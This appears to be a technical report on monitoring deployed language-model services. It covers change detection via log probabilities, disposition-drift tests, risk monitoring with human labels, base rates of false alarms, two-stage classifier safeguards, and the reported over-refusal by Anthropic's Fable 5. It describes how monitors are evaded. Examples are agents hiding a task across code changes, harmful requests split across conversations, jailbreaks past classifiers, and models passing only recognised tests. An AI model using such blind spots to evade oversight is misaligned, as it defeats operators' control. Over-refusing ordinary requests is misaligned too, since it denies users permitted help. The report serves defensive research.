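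An operator that rents a model through an API especially needs such a test, because the provider may change the model without notice. Even the model's owner can miss a change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went unnoticed for weeks.

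### Log probabilities of a single token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare token probabilities rather than full answers, which vary so much that comparing them takes many queries. They send the single letter "x", request one output token and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which some APIs report.

These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. The server processes several users' requests together, which slightly affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different hardware. The method therefore treats each reply as a sample. It collects one group of replies before a possible change and one after, averages each token's log probability within each group, and computes

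S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

where ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first group and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second, S is 0.15. If S is larger than nearly all the values from shuffled replies, as in the test for MMD, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. A test that used 100 algebra questions did so only when about 6% of the weights were removed, and MET, which compares longer responses, only when half were removed.

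| Method | AUROC over all altered versions | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty intervals for the first two AUROC values overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it clearly costs less.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one ordinary fine-tuning step moved the weights about 3,000 times as much as one LoRA step. Operators usually train for many more steps than one, so a typical LoRA fine-tune should be easier to detect.

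Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared adjacent windows of 24 replies and reported a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with published weights, where users might expect more stability.

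The changes remain unexplained. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without a confirmed list of changes, we can't tell how many of the 37 detected changes were real or how many others the test missed. In at least one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens.

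The method also has limitations. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A change that affects only the length of replies might not alter the first token. And a provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the letter "x" and return the old log probabilities.

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which the model gives two possible first tokens almost equal scores. At a very low temperature (the setting that controls randomness), a model nearly always chooses the token with the higher score, so even a tiny change in the scores can determine which token it returns. If a change raises one of two equal scores by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

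B3IT finds such prompts by sending each random input three times and keeping the inputs that don't always get the same answer. For most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The later checks cost about one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text.

### Testing whether behaviour has got worse

A test of one token can show that a model has changed, but not that it has become more dangerous. To show that, the fixed prompts must concern the behaviour in question, and someone must grade the answers. Kaplan (2026) built such a test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and measured how large a change it could miss.

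The test has 30 questions about self-interest (does the model decline resources or powers its task does not require?) and 30 about oversight (does it accept being stopped or modified?). Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests from a public benchmark. A second language model judges whether each answer is aligned, and the score is the percentage judged aligned.

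Kaplan asked each model every question twice to measure the noise. The model was the same both times, so any difference was due to chance. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The judge added little to this noise. When it labelled the same 600 answers again, 98.5% of the labels did not change, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better judge.

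Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The smallest detectable change was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and oversight, depending on the model and its settings, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests.

To see whether the test worked, Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between training runs. The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off.

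| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the result with reasoning on ruled out a change of more than about 3 points. This limit was among the tightest in the study, but it does not account for differences between servers, which were also as large as 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. A result of "no change" therefore applies only to the setting tested, and an operator should test each reasoning setting its service uses.

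A single overall score would also have hidden the problem. In a preliminary run, fine-tuning on only harmful answers lowered the average score across seven kinds of behaviour by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points, but averaging shrinks a fall in one behaviour to about a seventh of its size. A behaviour chosen for its large effect will often show a smaller one when tested again, so Kaplan then wrote new questions for self-interest, which gave a fall of 12 points.

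The choice of comparison model also matters, because an operator that compares its fine-tuned versions only with one another would miss a drop in refusals from the original model. After fine-tuning on correct medical answers only, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with earlier research.

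This test is much too small to measure rare failures precisely. Kaplan calculated that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. The questions also look like test questions, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass. Kaplan found that answers to the more test-like questions changed no less than answers to the others, but did not study models that deliberately hide a change.

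### Harmful and harmless shifts

Fixed prompts also become outdated. A list written in January will not contain a jailbreak invented in June. And because the list isn't a sample of what users send, it can't show how often the service does harm. To estimate that, an operator can draw a random sample of live conversations and ask people to label each one as harmful or harmless.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do not matter. They call a shift harmful if it raises the error rate, or another chosen measure of risk, by more than a tolerance ε:

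R_live > R_reference + ε

Any other shift is benign, however easy it is to detect. They illustrated this with a network that reads handwritten digits, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and several distortions of the images, including blurring them and drawing zigzags across them. To a person, moving and slightly deforming the digits looks least harmful, but it was the only distortion that consistently caused a harmful shift. A monitor that measured how different the images looked might well have ranked these distortions wrongly.

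Because neither risk is known exactly, the test raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the live risk exceeds the upper bound on the reference risk plus the tolerance. If the upper bound on the reference rate of harm is 1.2% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live rate exceeds 1.7%. Like the betting tests described earlier, these bounds limit the total chance of a false alarm however often the operator checks.

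### Combining human labels with automatic scores

People can label only a small part of the traffic, while an automatic judge can score nearly all of it but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled conversations to correct the judge's average:

estimated risk = judge's average on unlabelled conversations + average of (human label − judge's label) on labelled ones

Suppose the judge marks 3.0% of 10,000 unlabelled conversations as harmful. On 500 others, it marks 3.2%, while people mark 2.0% of the same 500. The correction is −1.2 points, so the estimate is 1.8%. If the operator chooses the labelled conversations at random, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

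*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a continuous test of a small language model. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while one that used only the true labels did so at about step 530.

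That saves only 30 of the 250 labels that the simpler monitor needed after the limit was passed. Better judges helped more, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. Zhang and colleagues accepted a false alarm rate of up to 25% in most of their experiments, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delay.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the glide software, simulates a service with 100 conversations a week, 20 of which people label. The true rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) is 28%, below the limit of 30%. An operator who computed a fresh confidence interval each week would have had false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the continuous monitor had none.

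In a second simulation, the rate starts to climb after week 15, and the monitor raises an alarm in week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%. The weekly rate passes 30% in week 18, but the monitor tests the average since week 1, which passes 30% only in week 25. Gathering enough evidence then takes another 13 weeks, even though the tutorial accepts a 30% chance of a false alarm. Regularly starting new tests would reduce this delay, as it does for betting tests.

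### Rare harms and the number of labels

Errors were common in all these experiments, but the chat service at the start of this report failed on only about 0.02% of prompts on ordinary days and 0.05% after the share of hostile prompts rose. Even a single check that reliably distinguished 0.05% from a known rate of 0.02% would need labels for more than 20,000 randomly chosen prompts.

Labelling a larger share of the conversations that a classifier flags helps if the operator weights the results correctly, but the operator will still know much less about the failures that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations and people label 500 from each group. If they find 10 harmful conversations in the flagged sample, the flagged group contains about 200. If they find none in the unflagged sample, the harmful share of that group could still be as high as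 0.6%, with 95% confidence, which is almost 6,000 of its 990,000 conversations.

Several methods from 2026 are designed to make each label more useful. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether a model update has improved accuracy, reduced it or left it about the same. According to the paper, correcting a judge's scores can at best halve the number of labels needed, unless the judge is more accurate than the model. The method therefore also uses the judge to choose which prompts people should label.

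*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges with human labels for 5% to 15% of the items. In its tests, the guarantee against errors held even when all the judges were wrong in the same way on about 8% of cases, because the guarantee depends on random human checks rather than the judges' accuracy.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) start from the judge's recall and false positive rate, which an operator can estimate from a small labelled set. If θ is the true failure rate, then

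share flagged by the judge = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

If a judge with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 2.5% of outputs, the implied failure rate is about 0.57%. But if the judge's false positive rate is really 2.4%, the failure rate is only 0.11%. When harms are rare, a small error in measuring the judge's accuracy can therefore affect the estimate more than a large change in the model does.

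### When the judge changes

The judge is often a rented model too, and an update by its provider can distort the measured harm rate just as a stricter classifier can. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. The answers and human labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

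One betting test tracks the live scores and another tracks this gap. If the test on the gap raises an alarm first, or soon after the test on the live scores, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a different version of Gemini, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When a new prompt made the judge stricter, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary statistical test on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

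The same study also tested a slight fall in quality on only one topic. A test of the overall average never detected the fall, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, but separate tests for each topic detected it at all three levels.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, one token | Very small changes in the weights or the system that runs them | Whether the change is harmful, and anything that users do differently | Cents a year for each endpoint | Roughly a day with one query an hour |
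| Fixed questions with a judge | Changes of about 3 to 11 points in the behaviour tested | Rare failures, new attacks and settings not tested | Hundreds of answers and judgements per run | Until the next scheduled run |
| Labelled sample of live traffic | A rise in actual harm, whatever its cause | Very rare harms and those that labellers can't recognise | Continuing human work | Often hundreds of labels, which may take days or months |
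| Anomaly scores on prompts | Unusual prompts and changes in traffic | Model change, and harm from ordinary-looking prompts | Little computing and few or no labels | Less than a second for one prompt, and tens to thousands of prompts for a change in the stream |

The one-token test costs less than the fixed questions, which suggests running it all the time and repeating the questions whenever it raises an alarm. Sampling and labelling have to continue in any case, because a new jailbreak can raise the harm rate without changing the results of either test.

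An operator that controls its own updates can also send a sample of last month's user prompts to both the old and new versions of the model before release. Comparing their responses to the same real prompts can reveal a harmful change before it reaches users.

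## How many alarms are false, and what they cost

Scoring every prompt takes little computation, but someone has to deal with the prompts the detector flags, and most of them may be harmless. The harmless share depends largely on the base rate, the proportion of all traffic that is attacks.

Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, and 1 in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt. Its detector has a recall of 95.8% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as the detector that Piet and colleagues did not retrain. It would flag 958 of the 1,000 attempts, but also about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

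If π is the base rate, the calculation is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Attempts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 958 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Recall rises to 99.7% | 997 | 9,999 | 9.1% |
| False positive rate rises to 1% | 958 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
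| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 958 | 1,000 | 48.9% |
| Only 1 prompt in 100,000 is an attempt | 96 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 8% of prompts are attempts | 766,400 | 9,200 | 98.8% |

Raising recall to 99.7% is worthwhile because the detector then misses 3 attempts a day instead of 42. But it hardly affects precision, because harmless prompts are so numerous that they produce nearly all the flags.

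A detector's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false positive rate. Here it is 958. For half of the flags to be correct, it would have to equal the number of harmless prompts per jailbreak attempt, which is 9,999. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, proves the general rule and gives the example of a 3% base rate, which requires a ratio of 32. A jailbreak detector in this service would need about 300 times that.

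### Lessons from network security

People who monitor computer networks met this problem long ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are correct. Lowering recall to 70% reduces this only to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are correct, even with perfect recall.

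Axelsson worried most about how people would respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. He also repeated an old piece of security lore that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will probably be lax if it goes off. An attacker on a chat service has a similar advantage if its reviewers have learned that most flags are harmless.

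Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why security teams rarely used anomaly detection although researchers had studied it for years. They pointed to the high cost of errors, the great variety of normal traffic, and what they called a semantic gap, meaning that a detector flags unusual activity but an analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack. They recommended building detectors for narrow, well-defined threats. Their reasons and their advice apply equally to monitoring prompts.

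### The base rate behind a published precision

Tests of language model monitors often assume that bad events are fairly common. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors that look for agents acting against their instructions. One monitor, a language model used as a judge, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. In a test set where 8.1% of the cases were bad, 60% of its alerts were correct. If 1 case in 10,000 were bad, fewer than 1 alert in 500 would be correct.

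*StepShield* describes 8.1% as realistic, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical actions, uses 8% for the same reason. That figure estimates how often users send malicious requests, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that it is only a rough substitute for how often models misbehave. The right figure surely differs between services. An operator can estimate its own by labelling a random sample, but if the base rate is 1 in 10,000, labelling 10,000 prompts would turn up only about one attempt.

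A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of the cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. When 0.1% were, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. Precision also depended heavily on which harmless cases were in the test, because several detectors flagged harmless cases that resembled attacks much more often than ordinary ones. Two services with the same detector and the same proportion of attacks can therefore see very different precision.

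### Two causes of the same rise in flags

An operator who watches only the daily total could still notice a rise in attacks if the number of false positives stays fairly steady. In the example, the detector raises about 10,960 flags on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of about 105 if prompts are independent. If attack attempts double, the total rises by about 960, or nine standard deviations.

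But if the false positive rate moves from 0.10% to 0.11%, the total rises by about 1,000. This rise is just as clear statistically, and you can't tell it from the doubled attacks by the count alone. A small change in the users would be enough to cause it. If 1% of the traffic started to come from a new group whose harmless prompts the detector flags 1.1% of the time, the overall rate would rise to 0.11%.

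Labelling a random sample of the flagged prompts can distinguish these causes. About 16% of the flags are now correct if attempts have doubled, but only about 8% if the false positive rate has risen. In a sample of 300 flags, reviewers would find about 48 attempts in the first case and 24 in the second, a difference that sampling error would seldom hide. The labelling would take a few people a day or two.

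### A monitor on mixed ordinary traffic

Leong measured how much a mixture of harmless prompts affects a drift monitor. The prompts were ordinary requests from a safety dataset, conversations with an open-source assistant, programming questions, creative writing and longer conversations. DeBERTa, one of the four classifiers in the main experiment, scored them, and a KS monitor tracked the scores.

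With thresholds set on prompts from a single source, the monitor raised false alarms on 4.3% of streams from that source and on 23.4% of mixed streams. After Leong recalibrated the thresholds on mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. Recalibration solved the problem in this test, but the new thresholds will also go out of date if the mixture changes, for example if the share of creative writing grows.

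Creative writing caused most of the problems. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed all prompts scored as unsafe before running the KS monitor, but the remaining creative prompts, all with low scores, still had a different enough distribution to set it off. A real service can't remove prompts this way. If creative writing made up 15% of the traffic in the example, the detector would flag 930,000 creative prompts a day at the same 62% rate.

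This was one exploratory test on 3,768 prompts with one classifier, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere. Removing high-scoring prompts also left the mixture with only about 2% programming questions instead of the planned 15%. The CUSUM results contradict each other. In one run it raised false alarms on nearly all mixed streams, while in another its false-alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why and makes no claim for CUSUM on mixed traffic.

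### Many signals at once

Operators usually watch several signals at once. A dashboard might show 50, including refusals, user reports and blocked tool calls, each with a false alarm rate of 1% per day. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Splitting each signal by 20 languages produces 1,000 series and, at the same rate, an average of ten false alarms a day.

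In practice, signals tend to move together. A popular new game can raise prompt scores, refusals and user reports on the same afternoon. This makes false alarms less frequent than calculated, but they come in groups. A team may then mistake five related alarms for five independent pieces of evidence.

The usual correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the signals. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm below 5%, each of the 50 signals gets a rate of 0.1%. For a normally distributed signal, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations, so the monitor will miss some smaller changes or detect them later.

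Combining detectors for single prompts has the same drawback. Leong tested whether other classifiers disagreed with DeBERTa on 49 prompts that an automatic attack had altered so that DeBERTa scored them as safe. The best single classifier caught 46, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. Each classifier's threshold allowed alarms on about 5% of clean prompts, so the pair could flag up to about 10% of them and all three up to about 15%. Leong did not adjust the thresholds to offset this, and doing so might shrink or eliminate the pair's advantage.

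### A second check on flagged prompts

The most common answer to the base-rate problem is to screen every prompt with a check that takes little compute, then examine only the flagged prompts more carefully. In the example, suppose a second check confirms 95% of the flagged attempts and 5% of the flagged harmless prompts. This leaves 910 attempts and 500 harmless prompts, for a precision of 65%. Overall recall falls from 95.8% to 91% because the second check misses 5% of the flagged attempts.

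The harmless prompts that reach the second check are those that already looked like attacks, so the second check may flag many of them too. Leong found that GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. If the 0.7% rate held for the 10,000 false positives in the example, only 70 would remain, but it probably would not hold. A model misled by the same words as the detector might confirm half of the 10,000, and precision would then be about 15% rather than 65%.

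*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's activations, scores every exchange with almost no extra compute. When the score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

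In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. At 10 million prompts a day, this would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 flagged prompts. Even if those 5,000 included all 1,000 attempts in the example, precision would be only 20%. The system's actual precision is unknown because the paper does not report how many flags were correct.

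The saving in computing is much clearer. The two-stage system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. The testers were paid to attack the system, so these results do not measure its recall on ordinary users' attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the language model agreed with each other less than two language models did, which is one reason to combine them. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it shows that the two stages miss different attacks, not that they raise different false alarms. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

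*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a language model. This limits the computation needed, but an attack that gets a confidently low score from the probe never reaches the stronger check.

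### Grouping flags by account or topic

Several flags from one account are usually better evidence of an attack than a single flag. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come from 100 accounts with ten each, and the rest of the traffic comes from 2 million accounts with about five prompts each. If false positives are independent, only about 20 harmless accounts will get two or more flags in a day, compared with nearly all 100 attackers. If an operator reviews only accounts with at least two flags, about 83% of the accounts it reviews will be attackers.

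This result depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A novelist who writes about poisoners can set off the same classifier ten times in an evening. If the 10,000 false positives come from 2,500 such users with four flags each, the operator will review 2,600 accounts, and fewer than 4% will belong to attackers. Counting flags would then make precision worse. An attacker can also avoid the second flag by spreading attempts over many accounts.

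Grouping by wording or topic works better against attackers who use many accounts, because near-copies of one jailbreak fall into one group. It also saves reviewers work. If 600 of the 958 flagged attempts are copies of a single jailbreak, a reviewer can confirm a handful and treat the rest together. Similarly, a reviewer who looks at one cluster of pharmacology questions may be able to dismiss hundreds of false positives at once.

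*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers how a security team should respond to alarms when few users are hackers. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", under which the team waits before acting on an alarm. For a chat service, waiting makes sense if an attacker needs many answers to do harm, but is dangerous if one answer is enough.

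### Thresholds that match reviewers' capacity

If a reviewer needs three minutes per flag, reviewing the 10,957 flags in the example takes about 548 hours a day, the full working day of nearly 70 people. An operator with ten reviewers can examine only about 1,600 flags a day, so it could set the threshold so that they see only the 1,600 with the highest scores.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results by the share of cases flagged, for a detector of agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. When the detector flagged the top 10% of cases, it found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. When it flagged the top 5%, it found 51%. At the same two rates, the strongest language model judge found 13% and 6%. Results in this form are useful to a team that knows how many cases it can review. However, the detector's precision depends on the base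 rate of false claims, which the figures imply was about 7%.

A fixed quota has a serious weakness as a warning system because reviewers receive 1,600 flags a day whether or not there is a wave of attacks. During a wave, the threshold rises instead of the count, and recall may fall just when more attacks arrive. The operator should therefore also record how many prompts exceed the old threshold each day and reserve some of the reviewers' time for randomly chosen prompts. Rao and colleagues list how to divide the work between automatic and human checks as one of their open questions.

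### Refusal rates that Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published figures for several of its systems, but they count different things:

| System | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, early 2025 | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Conversations |
| Two-stage system, December 2025 | 0.05% flagged | Queries |
| Claude Fable 5 at its release, June 2026 | Safeguards triggered in under 5% on average | Sessions |

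The 0.38% figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and represents a difference of about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues present the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an improvement, but most of it came from something other than the final design, perhaps new thresholds or the different unit. In their own comparison, the rate was already 0.073% for the previous generation of the system and 0.036% for a two-stage version without the probe.

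The figure for Fable 5 comes from a statement quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026). It is a share of sessions, and a session contains many requests, so the hundredfold gap between it and 0.05% overstates the difference per request. If each session had 20 independent requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Fable 5's safeguards also covered more subjects. None of the three figures is a false positive rate, since each may include requests that the system was right to block.

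Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5's classifiers a "safety margin", a range of requests that they block even though the requests are probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). At the end of June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85% in tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anyone measuring risk by these flags would have seen a rise in July and a steep fall in August, even if users had asked the same questions throughout.

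Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Blocking is worthwhile if

P(attempt | flag) × cost of a missed attempt > P(harmless | flag) × cost of a wrongly blocked prompt

At the example's precision of 8.7%, blocking flagged prompts is justified when missing a real attempt is more than about ten times as harmful as wrongly blocking a prompt. That ratio is easy to accept for help with a biological weapon, particularly if the blocked user still gets an answer from another model, but not for a rude joke. A flag that leads to a banned account or a report to the police needs far better evidence, because a mistake does much more harm.

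### Who is wrongly flagged

False positives affect some users more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which affected biology students, doctors, nurses, and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results. The August update was meant to help these groups. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still get answers from a less capable model, because Anthropic considers their questions useful for both good and harmful purposes.

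Security researchers have a similar problem, because looking for a weakness to repair can require the same request as looking for one to exploit. Claburn reported that Fable 5 refused harmless questions soon after its release, and that security researchers had complained about the same problem with earlier models. These complaints do not show how often each group was affected. People who study jailbreaks are probably flagged more than anyone, because their work consists of sending the prompts that the detector is meant to catch.

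The best evidence on false alarms for speakers of less common languages comes from a test by Feng and colleagues, in which adding Mahalanobis distance to a classifier made it flag nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. If 1 prompt in 1,000 in the example were in Swahili, a detector that did the same would flag nearly 10,000 of them a day, about as many as it would flag among all other harmless prompts. Leong's test with Singlish used mostly harmful prompts, so it can't show whether ordinary safety classifiers treat dialects fairly. Anthropic did not break down its published rates by language.

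Past false flags can add to the harm. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* describes a simplified model in which the authorities watch one group more closely than another. The extra records lead to more false alarms and lower the best precision any tool can reach for that group, even if both groups commit the same number of offences. An operator that scores accounts by their past flags could create the same effect for nurses, novelists or Swahili speakers.

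An operator can check for this by running the detector on prompts from each group that people have confirmed are harmless. With 1,000 prompts per group, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1 flag, and a rate of 1% produces about 10. Exceptions for verified users are another remedy. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals less restrictive biology safeguards on some of its models. Such exceptions help a virologist whose employer can vouch for her, but not a student or a novelist with the same question.

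## Failures that leave no anomalous prompt in the logs

Even a detector with no false positives would miss many failures, because the prompts that precede them can look normal. The harm may be in the answer or in a combination of prompts, or it may come from a document or a tool. The log may also have a wrong score for the prompt, no score, or no record of the prompt.

### Common questions and long conversations

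Suppose a model receives a million prompts a day, and in 5,000 of them users ask how much fever medicine to give a small child. If 2% of the answers to that question give a dangerous dose, the model produces 100 dangerous answers a day. An anomaly score or a drift monitor on the prompts would not detect this failure, because the question is ordinary and only the answers are wrong.

A random sample of 500 prompts would include two or three of these questions and probably no wrong answer. Grouping common questions by topic and checking each group separately would work better. A pharmacist who reads 200 answers to this question has about a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong dose. Rare questions remain a problem, since nobody can check every topic this way.

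Harm can also build up over a long conversation. For example, a user might ask for a diet plan and then, over several weeks, keep asking for slightly smaller meals until the plan is dangerous. A classifier that reads one message at a time might score each request 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5. The operator could keep a running total for each conversation, as CUSUM does for a stream. If 0.2 is subtracted from each score, every request adds 0.1, and the total reaches 1 after ten messages. But a long, harmless conversation about a crime novel might reach the same total.

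*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller record of each conversation that tracks how far the subject has moved, what the user has disclosed and whether the model's refusals have softened. Giving a monitor more text may not be enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over many proposed code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed the task, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

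### Requests split across conversations and accounts

A person who plans to impersonate a bank might ask for a login page in one conversation and a polite password reminder in another. Web developers make both kinds of request every day, so only the combination is suspicious. A monitor that checks each conversation separately will miss it.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a harmful request into parts helps an attacker. They tested nine models on two harmful goals and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the goal required. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts arrived one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Splitting made little difference for at least two of the models.

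The detector Magnet keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After each conversation, a language model marks which components the answers supplied, and the detector adds these marks to the user's earlier ones. If an attack has four components and three conversations produce the marks 1000, 0000 and 0010, the user's record is 1010, or two out of four. The detector flags the user when the share of components supplied passes a threshold. Harmless conversations and repeated requests for the same component leave the record unchanged.

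On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately had a recall of 44.6%, compared with 75.0% for Magnet. A third detector, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations and judged them together, reached 72.0%. Magnet's 3-point lead over the third detector amounts to only a handful of attacks, but both did much better than the detector limited to single conversations.

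The third detector was more vulnerable to dilution, however. When Isak and Dressman repeated one conversation's messages 25 times, the detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), which introduced this kind of selection, reported that a version with room for 50 fragments withstood both dilution and rewriting. The larger capacity may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tests.

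Magnet can only find attacks that experts have already broken down into components. I also expect false alarms on old accounts, because marks never expire and a web developer may collect every component of a phishing kit over a few years of honest work.

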